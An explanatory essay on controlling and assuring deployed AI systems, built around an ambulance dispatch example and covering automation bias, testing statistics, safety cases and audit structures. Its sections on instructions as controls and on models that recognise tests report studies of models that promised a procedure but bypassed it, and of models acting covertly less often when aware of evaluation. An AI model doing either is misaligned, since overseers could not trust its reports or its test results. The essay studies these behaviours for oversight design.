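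Working conditions affect how readily people defer to AI. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School offered half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Dispatchers seldom learn what happened to a caller, so the service could try sending them the hospital's findings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of 72 doctors in which one group was told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and saw a traffic light beside each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The light's colour came from the average rating of three other language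 models, so it adds another layer of checking but will tend to stay green for any error those models share.

People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a good alert. One randomised trial in the review by Lee and colleagues tested an alert that detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working as usual. Yet in the randomised comparison, dispatchers with the alert recognised 93.1% of arrests and those without it 90.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than one in five alerts was correct, which may have led dispatchers to discount them.

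### Why an instruction to a model is a weak control

An organisation can also write its control into the model's instructions, for example "ask the dispatcher before closing any call". This takes little time or money, but the model can still disobey the instruction, just as people can ignore a notice on the wall.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested how well AI models follow instructions about procedure. In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files by opening each one individually, as an auditor might require, but they also had a tool that handled files in a batch. Shin ran 240 sessions with four versions of the prompt and compared what the models wrote with the log of what they did. Under the default version, no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it each time.

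That result may overstate the disobedience. Shin summarises the default prompt as "check these files", so it is unclear how plainly the models were told to avoid the batch tool. When the prompt included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, but GPT-4o complied 0% of the time and Llama 3.3 10%. All six models are well behind the current ones, which may behave differently.

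In a follow-up experiment relevant to choosing controls, Shin took the batch tool away from three models, and average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%. Two of the models now always complied, with no change to their training. Similarly, an agent without permission to close calls doesn't need an instruction to leave them open.

Removing a tool can't help when the violation consists of skipping a step. Shin asked models to mask personal data before analysing it, without giving them a batch tool, and they did so in 4% of sessions. When the task was to record a reason for each decision, they complied in 97%. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards text people like, since written reasons improve the text and masking doesn't. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments didn't compare models trained on different rewards. Shin also presents a proof that a gap between promise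 and behaviour is inevitable when training rewards text alone. The mathematics shows that such training gives a model no incentive to follow the promised procedure, but Shin has to assume that models favour shortcuts to conclude that the gap is inevitable. Whether or not it is, an organisation that needs masked data can have ordinary software mask it before the model receives the file.

Reading the model's replies is a poor way to check compliance. In a majority vote, nine people who saw only the text identified none of 15 compliant sessions. The log shows what the model did, and in another experiment a single corrective prompt partway through corrected all 30 default sessions. A program that watches the log and sends that prompt would be both a detective and a corrective control, and it wouldn't depend on the model's description of its own actions.

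### Changes after launch

A control that works when it is introduced may not work months later. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six kinds. An organisation that monitors only compliance with the rules leaves out the other five: how the system functions, the infrastructure it runs on, how people interact with it, its security and its large-scale effects.

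Drift is a change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate. In ambulance dispatch, Lee and colleagues expect it to come from changes in terminology, protocols, the mix of cases and the resources available. Suppose call handlers get a new form on which "can't breathe" becomes a numeric code, and the system's error rate rises from 3% to 6%. It now misranks 120 life-threatening calls a year instead of 60. A dispatcher who still catches 80% of these errors misses 24 a year instead of 12.

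The service can't rely on counting how often dispatchers overrule the ranking to detect drift, because a falling count can mean either that the ranking has improved or that dispatchers have stopped checking it. To tell which, someone has to compare a sample of rankings with what the paramedics found when they arrived.

Suppliers also cause sudden changes. The software company may update its model overnight to fix a problem in another city. The ambulance service can ask in its contract for notice of updates and for time to run last month's calls through the new version before it goes live. It also needs the company to keep the old version available so that it can roll back.

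People sometimes put a system to a new use without changing the software. Suppose a manager notices that callers at the bottom of the list rarely need hospital, and starts using the rank to decide who gets no ambulance. A caller wrongly ranked at the bottom would then get no ambulance, where before they would have waited longer for one. The old estimates of harm no longer apply, so the service should review its list of hazards whenever it puts the system to a new use.

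### Finding failures and switching the system off

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether organisations discover their own failures. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to find out in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, using 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They excluded scams, malicious misuse and pure misinformation. They used automated text analysis, mostly keyword searches, to look for signs that organisations had done what nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and EU data-protection law call for.

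In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires of providers once a high-risk system is in use. Organisations' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. In 57.5% of the incidents, the system was recalled, suspended or removed, mostly after the harm was done.

These percentages describe public reports, and the organisations involved may have done more than was reported. If a company monitored its system closely but no journalist mentioned it, the keyword search would miss the monitoring. Failures that a company catches and fixes quietly seldom reach a public database, so the 5% doesn't measure the share of all failures that organisations catch themselves. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The 77.1% also isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because the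 Act's requirements for listed high-risk uses weren't yet in force.

The study's most striking contrast needs even more caution. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the Act's monitoring requirement, against 5.3% of the others. The two groups were bound to differ, because the researchers used the way an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring. The study does support the narrower conclusion that when an AI failure becomes public, the reports rarely show that the organisation found it first.

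To keep better records of its own performance, an ambulance service needs a simple way for paramedics, hospitals and families to report calls that seemed to be ranked too low. It also needs a named person to listen to each recording and decide what to do. This follow-up is easy to forget. A participant in a NIST workshop told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". If the service also records who spotted each misranked call, it can count how many it found before the family did.

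Somebody on every shift must also have the authority to stop using the system. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final say over each call, with set fallback procedures for interruptions, incomplete audio and disagreement with the model. Switching off the ranking for everyone is a bigger decision, and the duty manager is a natural person to make it. A written limit for switching off helps, such as two confirmed misranked emergencies in one shift. The service expects 60 of these errors a year, so with eight-hour shifts, two would fall in the same shift by chance only once or twice a year. The manager may also have less drastic options, such as returning to the previous version or letting the system move calls up the list but not down. She should be able to do any of this at any hour without asking permission, because if she has to wake the chief executive first, she may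 well hold off until a third emergency is misranked.

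## Testing whether the controls work

According to the ambulance service's risk register, dispatchers catch 80% of the emergencies the system ranks too low. Somebody has to check this, which requires a claim that specifies the event, the action and the number, such as "when the system ranks a life-threatening call too low, the dispatcher moves it up within ten minutes at least 80% of the time." "Our dispatchers provide effective oversight" is too vague to test well, because hardly any result could contradict it.

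Before looking at any data, the service should write down what would refute the claim. Otherwise, a call that a busy dispatcher took 11 minutes to move up tends to be counted as a success. The service then gathers evidence, for example by comparing a year of rankings with what paramedics found on arrival. Suppose it finds 55 wrongly ranked emergencies, of which dispatchers caught 44, or 80%.

The service still has to judge what the evidence leaves out. These records include only callers whom an ambulance reached. If hospitals know of five more who gave up waiting and took a taxi, dispatchers caught 44 of 60, or 73%, and the claim is false. If dispatchers had caught 54 of the original 55, the claim would still be true after adding those five callers.

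### Existence, design and operation

An auditor who reports that a control is "in place" could mean any of three things.

| Finding | Evidence for the nurse's review | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The written procedure, the rota, and one call followed from ranking to review | The procedure may be unable to catch the dangerous calls |
| It is well designed | A trial of the procedure on past misranked calls, and a calculation of the nurse's workload | Nobody may be following it |
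| It worked from January to June | A sample of her reviews, checked against recordings and hospital findings | July |

A nurse can carry out a badly designed control perfectly, for example by reviewing every call on time but relying on the same misleading notes that the dispatcher read. A well-designed control can also lapse, as when nobody books the second nurse for New Year's Eve. An auditor can't detect that lapse by visiting on one quiet Tuesday, and needs records from the whole period. The auditor should also choose which records to sample, because the head of clinical services might not think to include the worst nights. This is why SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers give their customers, come in two types. One covers the design of the controls on a given date, and the other also covers how they operated over a period.

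Auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as "the review operated effectively". Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a greater chance of error. The auditor says only that they found nothing to suggest that the review had failed. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the nurse's manager and look for odd patterns in the monthly totals. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might listen to a large sample of recordings and judge each call afresh. A board member who reads only the conclusion can take either report as confirmation that the review works.

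### What a test with no misses shows

Suppose the service puts 300 simulated life-threatening calls through the system and its dispatchers, and they miss none. If each call has the same chance *p* of being missed, independently of the others, the chance of a clean test of *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

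The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound for 300 calls is 1%, so the service could still be missing 20 of its 2,000 life-threatening calls a year.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular service's true rate is below 1%. A service with a true rate of exactly 1% would get a clean test about one time in 20, and its testers would then wrongly conclude that the rate was below 1%.

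The risk register's figure of 12 missed calls a year is a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of a clean test is 0.994³⁰⁰, or about one in six, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the service misses fewer than 12. It is much better evidence that dispatchers still catch more than half the errors. If they caught only half, the service would miss 30 calls a year, and a clean test would happen about one time in 90.

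| Test calls, none missed | 95% upper bound | Missed calls a year at the bound | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 | 83% |
| 300 | 1% | 20 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | About 1 in 70 million |

To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the service needs about 3,000 life-threatening calls without a miss, more than it receives in a year. Simulating them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. A single miss raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the service would then need more than 4,700 calls.

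A service should decide the number of calls in advance and report every run, rather than dismissing a miss as a fluke and testing again. With a true miss rate of 0.6%, four separate tests of 300 calls are more likely than not to include at least one with no misses. Reporting only that test would show very little.

The rule also applies to an auditor's sample of records. If an auditor checks 60 of the nurse's reviews and finds none late, up to 5% could still be late. She does about 50,000 reviews a year, so up to 2,500 of them could be late.

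### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that the test calls are a random sample of the calls the service will receive. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 people in mortal danger each year speak through an interpreter, and no test call uses one. The system could miss 30 of those 100 people without affecting the test result. Dispatchers may also behave differently during the test. Only one real call in 50 is life-threatening, and a dispatcher who has just heard ten simulated heart attacks will be expecting another. To keep the real proportion, the service would have to mix its 300 emergencies with 14,700 ordinary calls.

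The test calls may also depend on one another. If ten actors each read the same 30 scripts and the result depends only on the script, the 300 calls amount to only 30 independent tests. The bound is then 10%, or 200 missed calls a year. Real failures can also happen together. Safe Autonomy (2019), a blog about self-driving vehicles, lists events that could affect many cars in a fleet at once, including clock changes, blizzards and unfamiliar-looking pedestrians at Halloween. A heatwave could similarly affect many calls to an ambulance service at once, and a test using 300 calls recorded in a mild April would not reveal the problem.

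Random sampling doesn't measure what happens when people deliberately look for a weakness. If callers learn that anyone who isn't breathing goes to the top of the list, some may start saying "he's not breathing" when the patient has a sprained ankle, and people in real danger will wait behind them.

An update can make the result out of date. Replaying the same 300 calls will show which of them the new version ranks worse. But if the software company has used those calls to tune the system, good results on them are only weak evidence of how it will perform with new callers, and the service needs a fresh sample to calculate a bound.

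### A proposal to certify failure rates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an AI system should have to pass a statistical test of its failure rate before it is put into use. They point out that neither the EU AI Act nor the NIST framework gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking that a system meets one. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs over which it must hold, ε. The test then puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than δ.

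The test, called RoMA, takes an input the system classifies correctly and makes many copies of it, each with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the system gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, RoMA can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, averages the estimates over many inputs and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Both tools work without access to the model's internals.

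The advantage of separating the two stages is that the authority has to state publicly how many failures it will accept before anyone knows the test results. Outsiders can then repeat the test. But the guarantee holds only if the scores are normally distributed, there are no adversaries, ε is chosen fairly, and the test is repeated after every material update. When the altered inputs contain random typing errors, language models' scores often fail the check for normality. In one exhaustive comparison, RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but Levy and Perl accept that there is no formal certificate without normality.

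Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as their worked example, but they describe only the procedure and report no measured results. They take a limit of one failure per billion hours from aviation. They say Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a billion would require more than two quintillion inputs, even if the average failure estimate in the sample were zero. Testing a million inputs a second would take about 70,000 years. A limit of 1% would require only about 23,000 inputs, so the method looks more practical for modest limits than for the one in the example.

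A test that starts from correct answers also leaves out some of the worst errors. If a stroke makes a caller sound drunk, the system may rank his call wrongly at the start, so the call would never enter the sample. The certificate would show that small changes seldom alter the system's correct rankings, but the service would need another test to measure how many rankings are correct.

### What a red team can prove

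A red team deliberately looks for failures. Finding one is enough to refute a claim such as "the system never mistakes a stroke for drunkenness". But if paramedics invent 200 difficult calls and the system misranks 14, 7% isn't a reliable estimate of its error rate in ordinary use, because they designed the calls to be difficult. For the same reason, 200 attempts without a failure don't justify an upper bound of 3/200 on that rate.

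When a team searches for faults and finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find a fault if there was one. The service can measure this by having the software company plant ten faults in a copy of the system without telling the team. If the team finds only two of them, its failure to find anything else is weak evidence that the system has no other faults. Finding nine would justify more confidence, at least about faults that resemble the planted ones.

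Another method is to have two teams look for faults separately. Suppose the first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all faults, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the same obscure ones.

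A red team should report how long it searched, what it tried, and what access it had to the system. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the controls work if the team had two days with a public demo, but much stronger evidence if it had two months with the logs and the model's instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on experiments that put models in situations where they could secretly break rules or withhold information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers increased this awareness, and more often when they reduced it.

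This undermines the rule of three, which assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. If a model passes three thousand tests but recognises every one as a test, the results bound its failure rate only in tests it recognises, and running more of the same tests doesn't extend that bound to its behaviour in use.

Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by building them from records of real work, or by running a new model alongside the current one on live cases without acting on its answers. The risk that a model will recognize a test is minor for a simple ranking model that receives the same form in either case, but serious for an agent that reads emails and operates software. The ambulance service has a harder problem with its staff. It could slip simulated emergencies into live shifts so that dispatchers don't know which calls are real, but each simulated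 call takes attention away from somebody who may be in danger.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the argument needed to get from test results, logs and red-team reports to a decision to run the system. Safety cases have been part of British nuclear regulation since 1965. They spread to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into that disaster, saw them as a way for operators to demonstrate to themselves that their activities were safe.

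A safety case usually consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump, with the top claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Each term in the claim is defined. A design document identifies the pump, a user's guide describes routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The claim is then split into smaller ones about too much insulin, too little insulin and infection. These are split again until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

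One branch of the ambulance service's safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system and dispatchers together miss no more than 1% of life-threatening calls |
| Argument | A misranked caller waits too long only if the dispatcher also misses the error, so the test should cover both together |
| Evidence | 300 emergencies drawn at random from last year's recordings and mixed into ordinary work, with no misses |
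| What would defeat it | An update since the test, or a group of callers who don't appear in last year's recordings |

Setting out the argument lets a reviewer challenge it. For example, a caller who is ranked correctly can still die if no ambulance is free, so this branch of the argument can't support a claim that the whole service is safe. That gap would be harder to see if the reviewer had only the test report.

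*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies and governments use the same approach for frontier models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further aft. They had no means of reaching the fire, and they sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar airfield. As Haddon-Cave recounted in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), the crew of a Harrier saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first fire warning. All 14 people on board died.

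*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and met a hot-air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The duct dated from about 1969, an addition to it from about 1979, and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989. On this account, the valve that released the fuel and the duct both worked as designed, so a list of component failures wouldn't have included the accident, just as it wouldn't have included the ambulance caller who collapses while waiting.

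A safety case was supposed to find such hazards. Work on the Nimrod's ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

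BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards had both labels, so the figures can't be added together. One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct. The Review found that BAE Systems deliberately didn't tell its customer how much work remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team, which hadn't read them carefully, later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

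The case also contained errors that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority lists several:

| The safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The crew used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
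| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was a leak about once a fortnight |

Few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed, and none of them had helped write it. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

According to the Review, everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The rule of three shows how weak this reasoning was. Thirty years without a fire of this kind gives a 95% upper bound on the fire rate of one every ten years across the fleet. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, so by 2005 the relevant record was about 16 years long and the bound was closer to one every five years.

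More broadly, Haddon-Cave argued that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. They were long and obscure, outside consultants often wrote them, and some existed only to satisfy a requirement. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that auditors tended to check how a case was produced rather than whether it was any good. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". The Review recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" as a reminder not to assume safety. It also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

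### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, sees confirmation bias as a deeper problem than poor workmanship. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She says there is always some way to argue that a system is safe, whether or not it is. She thinks engineers should use hazard analysis to find problems early enough to change the design. In a 2020 talk, reported in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she described using hazard analysis to prove a system safe as futile.

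The Nimrod case fits this objection well, though Leveson overstates the Review's conclusion when she says it blamed the accident primarily on the use of safety cases. Her alternative, following a required process, is also open to confirmation bias, although Leveson (2014) wrote in *NYTimes*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that it isn't. The Nimrod project team had a safety management plan and didn't follow it. Even a team that follows every step of STPA has to judge which actions could be unsafe, and a team that expects to find nothing may not look very hard.

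Supporters of safety cases concede part of the objection. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call confirmation bias a credible criticism and describe the evidence that safety cases are worthwhile as "poor", since it consists largely of anecdotes and interviews. They reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases after a system is finished. They also point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence, so the useful question is when safety cases work better than the alternatives. Nobody has settled that by experiment, partly because it would mean paying for two safety programmes on the same system.

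Hawkins has since proposed a method meant to reduce this bias. After writing each level of claims, the team looks for ways the argument could be wrong and addresses them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the team updates it when the system or its use changes. In the ambulance example, the team would have to ask who might be missing from last year's recordings before relying on the test. The insulin pump example illustrates the method but can't show whether it makes teams less biased. Teams that want to finish a project can still choose challenges that are easy to answer.

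The dispute now extends to frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier models rely too heavily on tests at release, so that developers call a model safe because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. In aviation, they say, the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it. They want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

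Frontier developers have a harder task than aircraft designers, because they train a model's behaviour instead of specifying it part by part. They often can't explain why a design decision makes a harmful output unlikely, so the safety case has to rely more on tests, including some that the model may recognise as tests. But a safety case could still examine the choices developers make. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing a model's training to limit its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which a developer can do long before there is a finished model to test.

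## Where the three functions overlap and who should do each

Different readers within an organisation need different things from test results. Suppose a bank plans to introduce an AI system that blocks payments likely to be fraudulent. Before launch, the product team tests it on 100,000 past payments, 500 of them fraudulent. The system blocks 400 of the fraudulent payments, but also 995 (1%) of the genuine ones. It blocks 100 of 2,000 genuine transfers to relatives abroad, or 5%.

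The product team reads the test report to decide what to fix. It gives the system data on whom each customer has paid before, and in a second test the rate for transfers abroad falls to 2%. The risk team works out how much harm remains. The bank handles a million payments a month, so the system would still block about 9,350 genuine ones each month, including some people's rent. Internal audit checks whether the test was sound, for example whether the engineers had already used the same payments to tune the system. The compliance team puts the report in a legal file, as evidence that the bank tested the system and looked for discrimination.

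| Reader | Question | Possible answer | What is lost if this answer stands in for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | What should we fix before launch? | Transfers abroad, which we have fixed | Nobody has asked whether the remaining blocks do too much harm |
| Risk team | How much harm remains, and is it acceptable? | 9,350 blocked payments a month, acceptable if customers can reach us at night | The estimate may come from a bad test, and an acceptable risk may still be illegal |
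| Internal audit | Was the test sound? | Yes | A sound test can have a terrible result |
| Compliance team | Does the report contain the evidence the law requires? | Yes | The file can be complete however many people can't pay their rent |

When someone shortens a finding, readers can mistake it for the answer to a different question. For example, internal audit finds that "the test was sound", but the meeting minutes record that "audit is happy with the system". A director who reads the minutes then assumes that someone has judged the 9,350 blocked payments acceptable.

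### The three lines model

Many organisations divide this work using the three lines model. At the bank, the product team is in the first line and manages the system's risks. The risk and compliance teams are in the second line, which advises and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board.

The model developed in finance, although *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) notes theories that trace it to the military, sport or quality control. An international committee of bank supervisors suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which risk management failures had helped cause. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria,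 Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institutions had adopted it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, published the best-known version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and revised it in July 2020. The IIA (2020) said it dropped "defense" because decisions about risk involve seizing opportunities as much as defending. In a more practical change, the lines now describe roles rather than departments, and one team, or even one person, can have both first-line and second-line roles.

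Internal audit has to remain independent of management, so it can't give assurance on work that it runs or has recently run. If a bank's head of audit also runs legal compliance, the board needs a qualified outsider to audit compliance.

Schuett applied the model to AI companies. Research leads and product managers would form the first line, and mainly the risk team and the legal and compliance team would form the second. In 2022, Schuett found no public sign that big technology companies or AI research labs had adopted the model. The big companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. The labs usually had no internal audit team, so Schuett advised them to create one or give the job to at least one person.

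### Risk and compliance in the same line

According to Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, the 2013 version of the model placed risk management and compliance together in the second line. Most organisations still do this, and it has some advantages. A compliance officer who hears about a new court ruling on discrimination can tell the risk analyst at the next desk, and both can work from the same test report.

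But the two teams may compete for the same staff. When the department is short of people, it is likely to put the legal file ahead of estimating how many customers will miss their rent, because only the file has a deadline and, often, a fine attached. The head of the department may also give the board a single rating for "risk and compliance", which can look good because the legal file is complete even when there is a risk that nobody has examined.

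The teams' questions can also become too similar. Schuett observed that risk teams at big technology companies mostly dealt with risks to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. If the bank's risk team works this way, the compliance team will ask whether the bank is breaking the law, the risk team will ask what that might cost, and neither will ask what happens to the customers.

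Neither the risk team nor the compliance team can give the board independent assurance. The IIA describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their advice is part of how management makes decisions. For example, a head of risk who reports directly to the board may have spent six months helping to design the system.

### Does anyone end up responsible?

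A common criticism of the model is that it gives organisations a false sense of security. Schuett quotes Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At the bank, the product team might launch a doubtful system because the risk team has looked at it. The risk team might let it through because it expects internal audit to catch any problem, and internal audit might check only a small sample because two teams have already checked.

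Other critics doubt that the second line can challenge the first at all. Its staff may know less about the system than the people who built it, be too close to the people who profit from it, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. For example, the product team could run five tests and give the risk team only the best result, without mentioning the other four.

Defenders of the model reply that it does assign responsibility. Under the IIA's version, managing risk remains part of the first line's job, however many other people advise or check. Schuett recommends making the chief risk officer the single point of accountability for the risk management process, and warns that splitting responsibility between executives can dilute it. Schuett also argues that, without the model, gaps arise when two teams each assume the other is dealing with a risk, and that assigning roles explicitly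 helps close them.

This is a good way to decide whom to hold responsible after something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that people check as carefully when they know someone else will check after them. The bank could find out by planting an error in a test report, such as 50 fraudulent payments counted twice, and seeing which team notices it.

### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) examines how the third line might work at these companies. Outside evaluators such as METR already test particular models, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone checks the companies' wider governance and controls. They compared options using professional audit standards, theories of assurance and published work on AI governance. They didn't collect data from companies, so their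 conclusions about what works are reasoned judgements rather than measurements.

| Design choice | Options | Main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings date fastest |
| Who does it | Employees, an outside firm, or both | An employed head of audit who can bring in specialists has the most flexibility |
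| How often | Yearly, more often, on demand or continuously | Yearly is the baseline, with extra reviews after a shock and automated checks where possible |
| What auditors can see | Policies, procedures, staff and incident records, or the model's internals | Auditors who see only documents can't judge whether controls work in practice |

Governance audits, which examine matters such as who can stop a release, are cheaper than technical audits and stay valid for longer, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software vulnerabilities that it had left unpatched. An auditor would have had to check the servers as well as the policies to find those vulnerabilities.

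Keeping audits current is particularly hard for frontier companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company may release three more before its next yearly audit. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, is faster, but someone has to audit that software too.

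Better access for auditors also creates a security risk. An auditor may need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Employees can examine them inside the company's secure systems, which is one reason Gomez and colleagues favour keeping some auditors in-house. Outsiders may then doubt that the audit is impartial. An outside firm looks more independent, though it has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting services to the company. Bringing in specialists for particular audits reduces both problems but requires more coordination. If auditors can't see what they need, Gomez and colleagues want them to give only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

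The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to choose an arrangement of this kind. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether they manage large-scale risks adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who should do the checking.

### How banks challenge their own models

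Banks have had more practice at this than AI companies. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk. Model risk is the potential for harm when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misuses a sound one. The guidance's definition of a model covered any quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, so it would have included a system that gives each payment a fraud score.

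The core of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was independent validation. Validators were generally not supposed to have built or used the model, or to have a stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent party then had to review their work critically and run further checks.

The fraud system's validators would examine whether its design makes sense, for example why it treats a payment at 3 a.m. as suspicious when many customers work nights. They would compare the payments it blocked with those that turned out to be fraudulent. They would also keep monitoring it, because a system that works well for salaried customers may work badly once the bank starts offering accounts to students. Internal audit would assess whether this whole arrangement was effective.

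The guidance called its guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives, and one who doesn't understand the statistics lacks competence. If the head of payments can launch without reading the validator's memo, the validator has no influence.

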